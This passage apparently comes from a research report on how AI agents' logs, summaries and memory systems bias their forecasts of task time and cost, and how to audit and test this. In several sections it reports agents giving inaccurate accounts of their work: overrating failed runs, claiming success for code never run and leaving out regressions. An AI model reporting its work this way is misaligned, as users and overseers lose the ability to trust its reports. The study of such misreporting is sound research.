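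The researchers later asked two newer models to rate their own runs, in a separate message after each run. GPT-5.6 Sol still consistently overrated itself, giving scores in the mid-90s to some runs that had passed fewer than half the tests. Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave 86 to two runs that had scored 99.5 and 96.7.

Opus 5 may have underestimated its scores partly because they were so high. It averaged 96.8% on these tasks, which left almost no room to overestimate, while Sol averaged 82.0%. An agent that guessed 86 every time would underestimate its score by about 11 points at Opus 5's average and overestimate it by 4 at Sol's. On one task that went badly for both, rebuilding the programming language PHP, each guessed about 70, but their real scores were 7 and 14.5. Opus 5 could therefore be just as poor as Sol at recognizing a bad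 run, but have fewer of them.

These are ratings rather than records, and nobody tested whether a high rating led an agent to leave failures and detours out of its notes. The connection is plausible, because an agent that thinks its program mostly works has no reason to write down that half of it doesn't.

Detour retention also can't measure failures that never appear in the log. If the agent never ran a test that exposed the fault, a record of the run could keep every detour and still be wrong about the outcome. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, examined 300 submissions that failed grading. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still showed a failure. An auditor could have caught those 43 from the log. The true number may be higher, because agents often print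 only a summary of their test results. When the log contains no such evidence, someone has to test the finished work independently.

### Final reports compared with logs

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a report for the user, and a later session may have no other record of the work. Yang and colleagues took a random sample of real coding sessions and checked 435 such reports against the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

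A separate collection contained 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated how far the agent had succeeded. In one case, an agent added code to set up a database and reported that the tables would now exist. But the setup routine was discarding every command because each one began with a comment, so the user got the same errors as before.

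The 69% probably exaggerates how one-sided the errors are, because users who find a feature missing will complain but have little reason to when an agent was too modest. Some of the other errors had nothing to do with success. For example, one agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 when it had grown to 10.

A report can pass this check and still leave out failures and detours. "Fixed the import bug, tests pass" is true and the log supports it, so Yang and colleagues would count it as faithful. The 37% is a rate of false or unsupported claims, so the share of reports that leave out failed attempts could be much higher or lower.

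Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, and compared their final reports with logs of their work. Nine reports were inconsistent with the logs, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the task. In another 21 reports, the agent admitted partial completion or failure, and all of these were consistent with the logs. In several of the false reports, the agent vouched for code that it had never run in its final form.

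One report in that study both understated and overstated success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own results showed that one of them had scored 36 and 22. It also left out four tasks that had got worse in the version it delivered. To catch both errors, a scorer would need to look for understated as well as exaggerated success, and for omissions as well as false claims.

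Outright false claims of completion may be less common on short, simple jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and harness small coding tasks, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, but Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice. This test is much narrower than checking a report for any unsupported claim, so the result doesn't conflict with the 37%. Small tasks also involve fewer detours that an agent could leave out.

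When an agent wrongly reports success, some of the work happens after the report. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with the problem took a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time and an average of 12.7, not counting the time users spent finding the fault and replying. If the harness writes its note as soon as the agent reports success, the note will omit both the extra time and the failure that caused it.

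## Checking which past runs are stored and retrieved

Even accurate notes can make an agent forecast too little time if they cover only the jobs that succeeded. Suppose an agent has attempted ten similar repairs, each with a 90-minute limit. Six succeeded, in 20, 20, 30, 30, 40 and 40 minutes, and the harness stopped the other four at the limit. If the notes cover only the six successes, the agent will probably forecast about 30 minutes for the next repair.

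To catch this distortion, an auditor has to look for missing runs. A run can be missing because it was never recorded, because the memory system discards failures or merges similar entries, or because a search doesn't return it.

### Runs that leave no record

Memory systems often write their records only after a task ends. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), for example, a model extracts lessons from a run once the agent completes the task. If the harness crashes or the user cancels the job, there may be no completed run to learn from. Longer runs have more time to crash or be cancelled, so the missing runs are probably longer than the recorded ones.

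The same gap can affect estimates of how long individual tool calls will take. *TAO* (2026) describes a scheduler for servers that run agents. It estimates a call's duration from the average of earlier completed calls, plus a safety margin based on how much their durations varied. Calls that hang and never complete affect neither the average nor the margin. The margin also tends to shrink as more calls complete, so the estimate can become more precise while still excluding the calls that hang.

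### Memories built from successes

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early success-only memory for agents that browse the web. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. The system turns each run judged successful into one or more workflows and stores nothing from the others. Each workflow has a goal and the steps for reaching it, with placeholders for details such as product names. The workflows don't include the run's duration or the number of attempts.

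Leaving out failed runs can make sense when the aim is to complete tasks. When Ouyang, Yan and colleagues added failed runs to Agent Workflow Memory, its success rate on a set of shopping tasks fell from 44.4% to 42.2%.

The failures matter for forecasting, though, because they tend to be longer. In the same study, an agent without memory took more steps on failed tasks than on successful ones in all four groups of websites. The gap was largest on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, where failures averaged 15.7 steps and successes 8.6. The agent succeeded on only about a third of the GitLab tasks, so its average run took 13.3 steps, and a forecast based on successes alone would be about 35% too low. On Reddit, where failures averaged 7.6 steps and successes 6.1, a forecast made the same way would be only about 9% too low.

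A memory meant to store only successful runs may also contain failures. The model that Ouyang, Yan and colleagues used to judge runs was right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. If a judge were that accurate on both successes and failures, and 40 of 100 runs succeeded, it would approve about 29 successes and 16 failures. More than a third of the runs stored as successes would then be failures.

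Failed coding tasks also tend to use more tokens. Of the 500 tasks that Bai and colleagues used, all eight models solved 230 and none solved 100. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 than on the 230. The researchers suggest that models don't reliably detect when they can't solve a task, so they keep exploring and retrying. The increase varied widely, from less than half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to about two million for Kimi-K2. Discarding failed runs would therefore distort Kimi-K2's forecasts more than GPT-5's.

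Repeated runs of the same task typically differed in cost by a factor of about two, but sometimes by a factor of 30, and the gap was generally wider on expensive tasks. The more expensive runs weren't clearly the ones that failed. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off.

This suggests that storing only successful runs distorts forecasts mainly by leaving out hard tasks, rather than slow attempts at ordinary ones. If so, an agent that does one kind of job and nearly always succeeds may forecast almost as well without records of its failures.

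### Memories that also keep failures

ReasoningBank extracts up to three lessons from each run, whether it succeeded or failed. It also stores the original task and the full run, so an auditor could count the steps. But when the agent starts a new task, it receives only the titles and contents of the lessons, so it never sees how long the old run was.

Several newer designs keep failures in other ways. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GENMEM*, have a model compare successful, failed and unverified attempts, then write down procedures and ways to recover from errors. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) introduces DualPM, which keeps separate lists of lessons from successes and failures. DualPM looks for both kinds of lesson within each run, so the successful import fix could still produce a lesson about its failed attempts. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust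 Your Memory*, describe WikiTrace, which keeps every run unchanged and links each lesson to the run it came from.

*LIMBO* (2026) stores only successful sessions, but it measures how many tokens every session uses, including failures. It uses those measurements to decide when replaying an old session is worth the tokens.

| Design | Runs it learns from | What it stores | Duration or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
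| Agent Workflow Memory | Judged successful | Goals and steps | None |
| ReasoningBank | Successful and failed | Task, full run, lessons | No field, but steps can be counted |
| GenMem | Successful, failed and unverified | Procedures, conditions for using them, checks, recovery strategies | None described |
| DualPM | Successful and failed | Lessons, supporting evidence, when they apply, confidence | None |
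| WikiTrace | Successful and failed | Full runs, explanations of the outcome, lessons | No field described, but turns can be counted |
| LIMBO | Successful | Full sessions | Token cost, measured for the controller |

A memory system can therefore store failed runs without storing how long they took. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out a related gap in Agent Workflow Memory and four other memory systems, none of which reports a task's cost per run once the agent has a routine for it.

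The instructions for writing lessons can also lead the model to drop a duration that was in the log. *Memory as Belief* (2026) prompts the model to generalize one-off numbers and to trust successful runs over failed ones when they conflict. But "this took 60 minutes" is a one-off number, and a slow failure may be the only evidence that a job is difficult.

A memory that contains both successes and failures can also misrepresent how often the agent fails. The system in *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) makes eight attempts at each task and learns only from the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring. If seven attempts succeed and one fails, the memory receives one success and one failure. An agent that estimated its chance of success from those two would get 50%, although about 88% of its attempts succeeded.

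Researchers mostly choose between these designs by how well agents perform, and no single mixture of successes and failures has consistently worked best. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) compared memories of successes, failures and both. Shortened records of past runs worked best when they came from successes, but for one of the two models, general principles worked best when they came from failures. These results don't show which mixture gives the best forecasts.

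### Runs merged into one entry

A growing memory collects many similar entries, and some systems merge them. Jiang and colleagues started with 138,243 entries, which came from past experience and some collected skill documents, and reduced them to 30,577. The typical merged entry replaced three originals, but one replaced 316. DualPM keeps at most ten lessons from successes and ten from failures. It updates the lists after every 20 tasks, when there can be as many as 40 new drafts for each list's ten places.

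Merging records can push a forecast up or down because it removes information about how common each kind of job is. Suppose an agent has done nine repairs that took 10 minutes each and one that took three hours, for a mean of 27 minutes. If the system merges the nine quick repairs into one entry and keeps the slow one separate, the mean of the two entries is 95 minutes. If it merges all ten into a description of a typical repair, the slow job disappears and the agent may forecast 10 minutes.

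An auditor can detect this if each entry lists its source runs. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) argue for such links in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, so that people can trace bad advice to the run that produced it. Their system draws tips from clean successes, recoveries from errors and successes that took unnecessary steps. It merges redundant tips, so an auditor would need the links to count how many inefficient successes contributed to a tip. WikiTrace avoids the problem by never merging or deleting its lessons.

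### Records that a search returns

An agent may retrieve only a few records for a new task, even if its memory is complete. By default, ReasoningBank retrieves lessons only from the past run whose task description is most similar to the new task's. WikiTrace gives the agent all the lessons and lists the three most similar runs.

Two tasks with similar descriptions can take an agent very different amounts of work, even if both sound like quick fixes. Experts had estimated how long a developer would need for each task Bai and colleagues used. Of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour.

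A forecast based on a single retrieved run would be noisy even if that run were of exactly the same task. If token use varies roughly log-normally, a forecast copied from one earlier run is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 1.3 for the median of many runs.

Searches that favour recent records are more likely to return runs that reflect the current model and codebase, but they may miss a slow job from two months ago. Old durations can also become poor guides to new ones, because the memory itself changes how the agent works. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, agents averaged 6.1 turns per task with no memory, 5.4 with lessons from successes and 6.3 with lessons from failures. Agents also tend to copy the procedure in the records they see (*Experience Rot*, 2026), so a search that returns only quick successes may affect the work as well as the forecast.

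An agent may not read everything the search returns. In three simulated text environments, agents using WikiTrace opened a past run or its explanation in 22% of attempts at easy tasks and 44% of attempts at hard ones. An auditor should therefore record both what the search returned and what the agent opened.

### Estimating times when some runs never finished

In the example of the ten repairs, the four runs that the harness stopped at 90 minutes are censored, so their logs give only a minimum for the time they needed.

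The six successes have a mean and a median of 30 minutes, which is how long a repair takes when it works. The mean time spent on all ten is much higher:

> (20 + 20 + 30 + 30 + 40 + 40 + 4 × 90) / 10 = 54 minutes

The mean of 54 minutes per attempt is a good figure for planning attempts with a 90-minute limit. It is too low as an estimate of the mean time to finish, because it treats the four stopped runs as if they had finished at 90 minutes. The ten attempts took 540 minutes and produced six repairs, an average of 90 minutes of work per finished repair.

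The Kaplan–Meier method, which two statisticians published in 1958, estimates how long it takes to finish without guessing when the stopped runs would have ended. At each time when a run finishes, it looks only at the runs still going just before then. If *n* runs are still going and *d* of them finish, a fraction 1 − *d*/*n* continue. Multiplying these fractions together gives the estimated share of runs that are still unfinished:

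| Minute | Still going | Finish | Fraction that continue | Estimated share unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.6 |
| 40 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.4 |

The median is 40 minutes, the first time at which the share falls to half or less. No run finishes after that, so the estimate stays at 0.4 until the data end at 90 minutes. The method therefore can't give a mean or the time by which 90% of repairs would finish.

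Simple counting would give the same median here, because the harness stopped the four runs after all the others had finished. The method is more useful when runs stop at different times. If the user had cancelled one of the four at minute 25, that run would count among those still going at minute 20 but not at minute 30, and the shares would be 0.8, 0.8 × 5/7 = 0.57, and 0.57 × 3/5 = 0.34. The median would still be 40 minutes, and the estimate would use the run's first 25 minutes without assuming what would have happened next.

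But the method assumes that a stopped run was as likely to finish later as the runs still going. This assumption is wrong if people cancel runs that look stuck, and the error is large if the stopped runs could never have finished. Suppose the four repairs needed a permission that the agent didn't have, and the agent gave up on each at minute 10. If the auditor treats them as censored, only six runs are still going at minute 20. The estimated share unfinished falls to 4/6, then 2/6, then zero. The method would give a median of 30 minutes and imply that every repair finishes within 40, although four of the ten were impossible.

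If the harness had let those impossible repairs run to 90 minutes, the median would be 40 minutes again. Six of the ten repairs did finish in that time, but the four impossible ones would look as if they only needed longer. When some jobs are impossible, it is better to report both the share of repairs that finished (60%) and the median time for those that did (30 minutes).

An auditor can sometimes find out whether stopped runs needed more time or were stuck by letting a few continue. If two of the four stopped repairs finish after two hours, the 90-minute limit was probably too short for them, but if they are still repeating the same failed command, more time is unlikely to help. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses a similar method for software-engineering agents, treating their runs as censored and letting some continue, within a limited budget, past the point where the user's own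 run ended to learn more about how long they take.

### Counting the runs at each stage

To audit the whole memory, an auditor follows a group of runs from start to retrieval. The list of started runs should come from the harness or the provider's usage records, because the memory doesn't show which runs are missing from it. The auditor records how long each run lasted and whether it finished, then checks which runs are in the memory. If the system has merged entries, the auditor traces them back to their source runs.

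To check retrieval, the auditor can take each past run in turn, remove its record, and search with its request as if it were new. The auditor can then compare how long the retrieved runs took with how long that run actually took.

For the ten repairs, suppose the memory has no entries for the two that took 40 minutes, and a search for a similar repair returns three records:

| Stage | Runs | Minutes spent on each | Mean |
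|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 10 | 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40, and four stopped at 90 | 54 |
| Finished | 6 | 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40 | 30 |
| Stored | 4 | 20, 20, 30, 30 | 25 |
| Retrieved | 3 | 20, 20, 30 | 23 |

Losing the unfinished runs lowers the mean most, so a better search would barely help. In another memory the mean might rise at one stage, for example if the agent writes notes only about jobs it had trouble with.

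Some of these differences could be due to chance. Only one of the 15 ways to choose four of the six finished runs gives a mean as low as 25. The absence of exactly the two slowest successes from the memory is therefore fairly suspicious, but it isn't proof. An auditor would want dozens of runs before blaming a particular stage.

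## Testing whether the record changes the forecast

An auditor may find that a record omits 46 minutes of failed attempts, but only an experiment can show whether the omission lowered the agent's next forecast. A literature search found no experiment that varies an agent's record and measures the agent's forecasts of time or cost, so no one appears to have tested the whole process by which a distorted record leads to a wrong forecast.

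In the experiments closest to testing this, researchers show models their past successes and failures and then ask them how confident they are. In others, researchers vary an agent's history and measure what the agent does next.

### Past results and stated confidence

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python functions. A correct submission earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. Earlier contracts stayed in its context, along with any code it had submitted and whether that code had passed.

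The researchers built the series from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that none had. They used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so accurate forecasts would average 50%. Every model's average stayed above that, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed between the first contract and the ninth, while GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models became less overconfident.

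The drop may not be due to the past results alone. The instructions told every model that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence, and a reminder to reflect on past results appeared before each contract after the first. The reminder might have made a model more cautious. The same data could help separate the two effects, because by the ninth contract some series had contained eight solvable tasks and others eight unsolvable ones, all with the same reminders. If forecasts were lower after the eight unsolvable tasks, the results themselves probably mattered. The comparison would be imperfect, because a model learned the result only of contracts it had accepted.

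The history affected decisions more than forecasts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated chance of success only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, which is the ideal rate. A test of a record's effect should therefore also measure decisions, such as whether the agent takes the job or asks for more time.

These models were overconfident before they had any history, which is common. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%.

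*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with and without a record of an earlier quiz. Each of four models first played 50 rounds of the quiz, stating its confidence in every answer and receiving a score. The researchers then placed a replay of the quiz before new questions on other subjects. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it was right. The replay alone reduced this gap from 31 percentage points to 28. Asking the model to reason step by step, without the replay, reduced it to 17 points, and combining the two reduced it to 13.

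The history helped, but much less than reasoning about the question did. The replay was also more explicit than most agents' notes, because it kept a running comparison of the model's confidence with its accuracy and labelled the model overconfident when it was. For one small model on one set of questions, though, replaying 100 rounds gave a larger calibration error than replaying 50. An agent given its full log might likewise forecast no better than one given a good summary.

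In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models records of their own past tasks, including coding and other agent work. After finishing a new task, the model stated its confidence. Their system then found the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model had been about as confident, and calculated how often it had succeeded. The model also read short notes on those tasks, with the outcome and a lesson from each, and stated its confidence again. The final estimate was the average of the success rate and the model's second stated confidence.

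On AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, this estimate was much better at telling successes from failures. In a random pair of one successful run and one failed run, the successful run had the higher estimate about 86% of the time, compared with 72% when models relied on the run alone.

When the researchers shuffled the stored outcomes among the past tasks, the estimate became useless, and when they hid the outcomes, the improvement disappeared. Both tests altered the record and changed a stated probability. But half of the estimate is arithmetic on the stored outcomes, which shuffling would ruin however the model read the record. The estimate also concerns work the model has just finished, so it isn't a forecast.

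Recorded outcomes kept most of their benefit when they came from a separate judge that was right 91% of the time, but the model's own grades made the estimate worse than having no outcomes at all. The model misgraded exactly the tasks where it had been confident and had failed. An agent that writes "tests pass" after a failed job creates the same kind of record, so a researcher testing the effect of records should take the outcomes from an independent check.

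Adding failures to a record could also make a model less confident about everything. In a memory task reported in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), corrective feedback lowered models' confidence, but their confidence in an item didn't depend significantly on whether they had got it right. If an agent responds to records of failure this way, its time forecasts will rise equally for easy and hard jobs. That might reduce its average error without helping anyone tell which jobs will be slow.

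None of these records included a duration, though a measured past run can be very informative. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a formula that predicts the cost of an agent's run. For a task the formula had never been fitted to, the correlation between predicted and actual costs was 0.08. After one measured run of that task, it rose to 0.72. An agent's record usually covers a similar task rather than the same one, and an agent may use a measurement less well than a formula does. Still, the result suggests that a record without the cost or duration omits useful information.

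### Agents copy what their records contain

*Experience Rot* provides the clearest evidence that a record changes how an agent works. Six models used simulated calendar, task and mail services. In one case, an agent scheduled an event, and the service then renamed the field for participants without announcing it. The agent later received a similar request and could find the current documentation with one search.

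Agents with no earlier task in their history searched the documentation before acting in every run where it was the only source of the field names. They searched it in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. After an earlier task, agents searched in at most 6% of runs, even when the service had not changed. They searched more often, in 24% to 34% of runs, when their experience was in written notes instead of the conversation.

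The researchers also wrote some of the histories themselves. In one, the agent completed the earlier task and then read back the stored result to check it. Agents given this history checked their own new work in 84% of runs, compared with 17% for agents given a similar history without the check. Agents that had carried out the earlier task themselves checked their new work in 30% of runs. The comparison between 84% and 17% is more useful here because those two histories differed mainly in whether they included the check.

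*Experience Rot* builds on work by Xiong and colleagues (2026), who found that when a new task resembles a past one, agents given memories of past runs tend to produce outputs similar to the old ones. They call this experience-following, and it lets mistakes in a stored run spread to later work.

An agent that copies the steps in its record could easily plan too few. For example, if it planned from the one-line note on the import bug, it might expect one round of editing and testing instead of four, and its forecast would then be too low.

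But the experiments measured actions, and an agent can copy an action without changing its forecast. It might repeat the steps in the note and still answer "15 minutes" because that is its usual guess for a small repair. The record includes the action but may not include a duration to copy. Agents in AI Village did adopt each other's estimates of elapsed time, but those estimates were for work already under way, so they don't show whether a record changes the forecast for a new task.

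Copying can also shorten the job itself. An agent that skips the documentation saves a step, so a low forecast may be right if nothing has changed.

### Records also change the cost and outcome

A record of earlier work may change how an agent does the next task, so its forecast has to be compared with runs that used the same record. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on chains of five simulated science tasks. The model either carried its history from task to task or started each task in a fresh session. Carrying the history reduced the computing cost to 60% of that of fresh sessions, but the model solved only 17 of 96 new tasks with the history, compared with 30 without it.

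If the agent had forecast a 31% chance of success in both conditions, the forecast would have been right for the fresh sessions but 13 percentage points too high for the sessions with the history. A researcher who compared both forecasts with the fresh runs would have missed this error. The sessions with the history cost less overall, but if the 60% figure applies to those 96 tasks, each solved task cost about 6% more with the history than without it.

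More history can raise or lower a model's success. When Wisznia and colleagues removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, the share of fully correct answers to questions that require several searches fell by 9 to 23 percentage points for four models. On the science tasks, though, removing it raised the number of tasks another model solved from 3 to 20 out of 88. Researchers therefore can't predict how a record will change the outcome, so they can't correct for it afterwards.

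The researchers divide the effect of changing a history into two parts. The mechanical part is the change in cost if the agent writes exactly the same text, which anyone can calculate from the saved run. The behavioural part comes from the agent writing something different, and measuring it requires a new run.

Costs also depend on how much earlier processing the provider's server reuses through caching. For one set of recorded runs, removing earlier reasoning cost 1.74 times as much as keeping it when the server reused that processing, and 0.34 times as much when it reused nothing. A test of cost forecasts therefore needs the same server settings throughout, or a change in caching could look like an effect of the record.

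### Designing the test

The test needs pairs of similar tasks. The agent does one task in each pair and the harness saves the log. A fresh session of the same model then forecasts the other task, with one of four versions of the record:

| Record | What the new session sees |
|---|---|
| None | Only the new task |
| Full log | The complete log of the earlier task |
| Ordinary summary | Whatever the harness normally writes |
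| Corrected summary | The ordinary summary, with the measured duration and the missing failures added |

The most important comparison is between the ordinary and corrected summaries. If the corrected summary leads to longer forecasts, the ordinary summary's omissions were probably shortening them. If the forecasts are the same, the agent's errors must have another source.

The forecast made with no record shows what the agent would have guessed anyway. Comparing the forecasts made with the full log and with the corrected summary shows whether the summary still lacks something the agent can use, although a long log may also distract the agent.

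The agent could also give a longer forecast after the correction just because it has more to read, as may have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench. To check this, the researcher can add a fifth version with equally long extra lines that contain no information about time or difficulty. Two more versions, one with only the duration added and one with only the failures, would show which of them affects the forecast.

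An agent might also shift its forecast towards any number it sees. The researcher can test for this by showing it the duration of another job, clearly labelled as unrelated. If the forecast moves as far towards that number as towards the relevant one, the agent is anchoring on the number rather than learning from its past work.

The agent should forecast in one session and do the task in another, as in the AgentTime experiments. Both sessions need the same version of the record. The researcher also has to block access to other evidence of the earlier task. Otherwise, an agent with the ordinary summary could find the old log or work out the duration from file dates, and the four conditions would no longer differ as intended. Each session should start from an identical copy of the project, and a timer the agent can't control should measure the run.

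The researcher should repeat both the forecasts and the runs, because a single result mixes the effect being tested with ordinary variation. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko list the lack of repeated runs as a limitation of AgentTime. If runtimes vary as much as token counts did in the experiments by Bai and colleagues, the average of three runs would still have a standard error of about 20%. The researcher should also mix up the order of the conditions, so that the runs with one record don't all happen on a day when the provider is slow.

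Repeating forecasts for the same task can't replace testing a variety of tasks. Ten forecasts for one import bug show how consistently the agent judges that bug, but they are little evidence of how it would judge a database migration. It is better to calculate the record's effect separately for each pair of tasks, then average the effects and base the uncertainty on how much they differ between pairs.

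The test would pair each of four records with each of the 30 pairs, making 120 combinations. Ten forecasts and three full runs for each combination would take 1,200 forecasting sessions and 360 runs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put the model cost of their 666 runs without a requested duration at about $10,000 at list prices, or roughly $15 each. At that price, the 360 runs would cost about $5,400.

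An auditor with less money can start by comparing the forecasts an agent makes from two records. This shows whether the record changes the forecast, without anyone doing the new task. The auditor needs runs of the task only to find out which forecast is more accurate.

### Calculating how much of the error comes from the record

Suppose an agent's earlier episode took 60 minutes, but its summary lists 25. The agent forecasts 30 minutes for a similar task when given that summary and 55 when given a corrected one. Assume for now that the new task takes 58 minutes with either summary.

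Natural logarithms make it possible to add up errors that are really factors. An error of zero means the forecast was exact, and a negative error means it was too low:

> Total error: ln(30/58) = −0.66
>
> Error from the record: ln(30/55) = −0.61
>
> Remaining error: ln(55/58) = −0.05

The last two add up to the total, so the record accounts for about 92% of the error in this example. The remaining 0.05 is a difference of three minutes, which is much smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so there is no reason to try to explain it.

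The next step is to compare the change in the forecast with the distortion in the record:

> Distortion in the record: ln(25/60) = −0.88
>
> Pass-through: 0.61/0.88 ≈ 0.69

Pass-through is the share of the record's distortion that carries over to the forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale. A pass-through of 0 means the agent ignores the recorded duration, and 1 means its forecast changes in proportion to that duration. At 0.69, a record that gives half the true duration lowers the forecast by about 38%, because 0.5 to the power of 0.69 is 0.62.

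The two summaries must differ only in the duration for this number to measure how much the agent uses it. If the corrected summary also includes three failed attempts that the original left out, those attempts may explain some of the increase from 30 to 55 minutes. Adding only the duration gives a cleaner measurement.

Pass-through also becomes unreliable when the record is nearly right. If the summary gave 58 minutes for the 60-minute episode, and the forecast rose from 50 to 55 after the correction, the same calculation would give a pass-through of 2.8, even though the agent's answers could easily vary by five minutes by chance. With many pairs of tasks, it is better to plot the change in each forecast against the distortion in its record and fit a line, whose slope is the pass-through.

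Many summaries give no duration, so the researcher cannot calculate the pass-through, which requires a recorded figure. The researcher can still measure how far the forecast moves when the true duration is added (ln(30/55) in the example).

The share of the error can also be misleading when the agent has a bias in the opposite direction to the record's effect. Suppose the agent forecasts 90 minutes with the corrected summary and 58 with the ordinary one, and the task takes 58. The total error is zero because the −0.44 from the record cancels the +0.44 from the agent's tendency to overestimate.

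All of these calculations assume that the new task takes equally long with both summaries, which *Think or Remember* gives reason to doubt. Say the corrected summary lists the three fixes that failed. The agent skips them and finishes in 40 minutes, while with the ordinary summary it still takes 58. Each forecast then has its own actual time:

| Record | Forecast | Actual time with that record | Error |
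|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 30 min | 58 min | ln(30/58) = −0.66 |
| Corrected summary | 55 min | 40 min | ln(55/40) = +0.32 |

The correction still raised the forecast by the same amount, so the record's effect on the forecast is still −0.61. But the corrected forecast is now too high, because the agent allowed for the difficulties of the earlier job but not for what it had learned from them. If the researcher had compared both forecasts with the 58-minute run, the corrected one would have looked almost perfect.

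For forecasts of success, the researcher can compare the agent's overconfidence under each record without using logarithms. If the agent forecasts 90% with the ordinary summary and succeeds in 60% of those runs, it is overconfident by 30 points. If it forecasts 75% with the corrected summary and succeeds in 70%, it is overconfident by 5 points. Its overconfidence fell by 25 points, 15 because it forecast a lower chance of success and 10 because it succeeded more often.

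## Correcting the records and the forecasts

A developer should correct an agent's records before its forecasts. The forecasts can change when the records do, so a correction fitted to forecasts based on bad records may be wrong once the records improve.

### Letting the harness write the measurements

A model's report of how long its own work took is unreliable. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for jobs that had run for ten minutes. The harness can measure the time directly, because it delivers the task, starts every tool call and receives the final answer.

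Suppose that in the import bug example, the agent needed permission to delete the leftover module while the developer was at lunch. The request waited for 40 minutes, so the run ended at 10:40 instead of 10:00. The harness could write this record:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix the import error that stops the tests | Developer's instruction |
| Setup | Model, harness version, reasoning setting | Configuration |
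| Start and end | 09:00 and 10:40 | External timer |
| Elapsed time | 100 minutes | End minus start |
| Waiting for a person | 40 minutes | Times of the permission request and the reply |
| Working time | 60 minutes | Elapsed time minus waiting |
| Tokens | 1.76 million input, 30,000 output | Provider's usage figures |
| Rounds of testing | 4, of which 3 failed | Results of the test commands |
| Reason for stopping | Agent finished | Harness |
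| Outcome | Tests pass | Last test command |
| Log | Run 412, events 1–45 | Log store |

Predicting when the next fix will be ready requires the elapsed time and an estimate of any lunch break, while predicting how much work it will take requires the 60 minutes of work.

The three minutes that the tests ran count as working time, since the next job will need them too. If the agent runs a sleep command after finishing, the harness should record that time separately. But it shouldn't count every gap in the visible output as waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took explicit sleep commands as direct evidence of waiting, but point out that a gap doesn't prove the model had stopped reasoning. Parallel work also needs care, because two subagents that each work for five minutes at the same time add five minutes to the elapsed time but ten to the total effort.

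The external timer should be monotonic, as in AgentTime. A monotonic timer only runs forward, so a correction to the computer's clock can't make a run look shorter.

These measurements take almost no effort to collect, and the record adds perhaps one or two hundred tokens to a later session. The evidence that they improve forecasts is good but indirect. Agents with a tool that gave the elapsed time estimated the length of finished runs almost exactly, and people forecast better after an experimenter told them how long a task had taken. Neither result shows that an agent will use a measured duration well when it forecasts a new task.

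The measurements can still fail in several ways:

- If the harness crashes, it never writes an end time. It should save the start time immediately and update a "last active" time every minute, so that a crashed run at least leaves a minimum duration.
- A summarizing model may drop or rewrite the figures. The harness should add them after the model has finished, and count from the start of the episode rather than from the last compaction.
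- A count of test commands misses attempts that the agent abandoned without testing.
- "Tests pass" covers only the tests that the agent ran. If someone later finds that the fix doesn't work, they need a way to change the recorded outcome.

### Keeping the log and linking to it

The measurements show that the import job was long, but not what went wrong. A reader needs the log to find that out, so each statement in a summary should link to the part of the log it is based on. One note on the import bug included the claim that "the package can't be rearranged". With a link to events 27–33, a later agent could see that one specific rearrangement had caused a circular import.

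Logs take up little storage. A run with 85,000 tokens of distinct text takes roughly 340 kilobytes, so a thousand such runs would fit in about 340 megabytes. Privacy is the bigger problem, because logs can contain passwords, customer data and private code. A company that has to delete old logs for this reason can often keep the measurements, which contain little sensitive information.

Links can also fail when the memory system rewrites its entries. Retrieval has a related problem, because revising an entry's text can change which searches find it. GenMem, a system by Jiang and colleagues, gives each entry a four-symbol address that stays the same when a model revises the text. A link to the log could use a fixed identifier in the same way. But GenMem merges texts that get the same address into one entry, so an auditor would need the entry to list every source run and the date of each revision.

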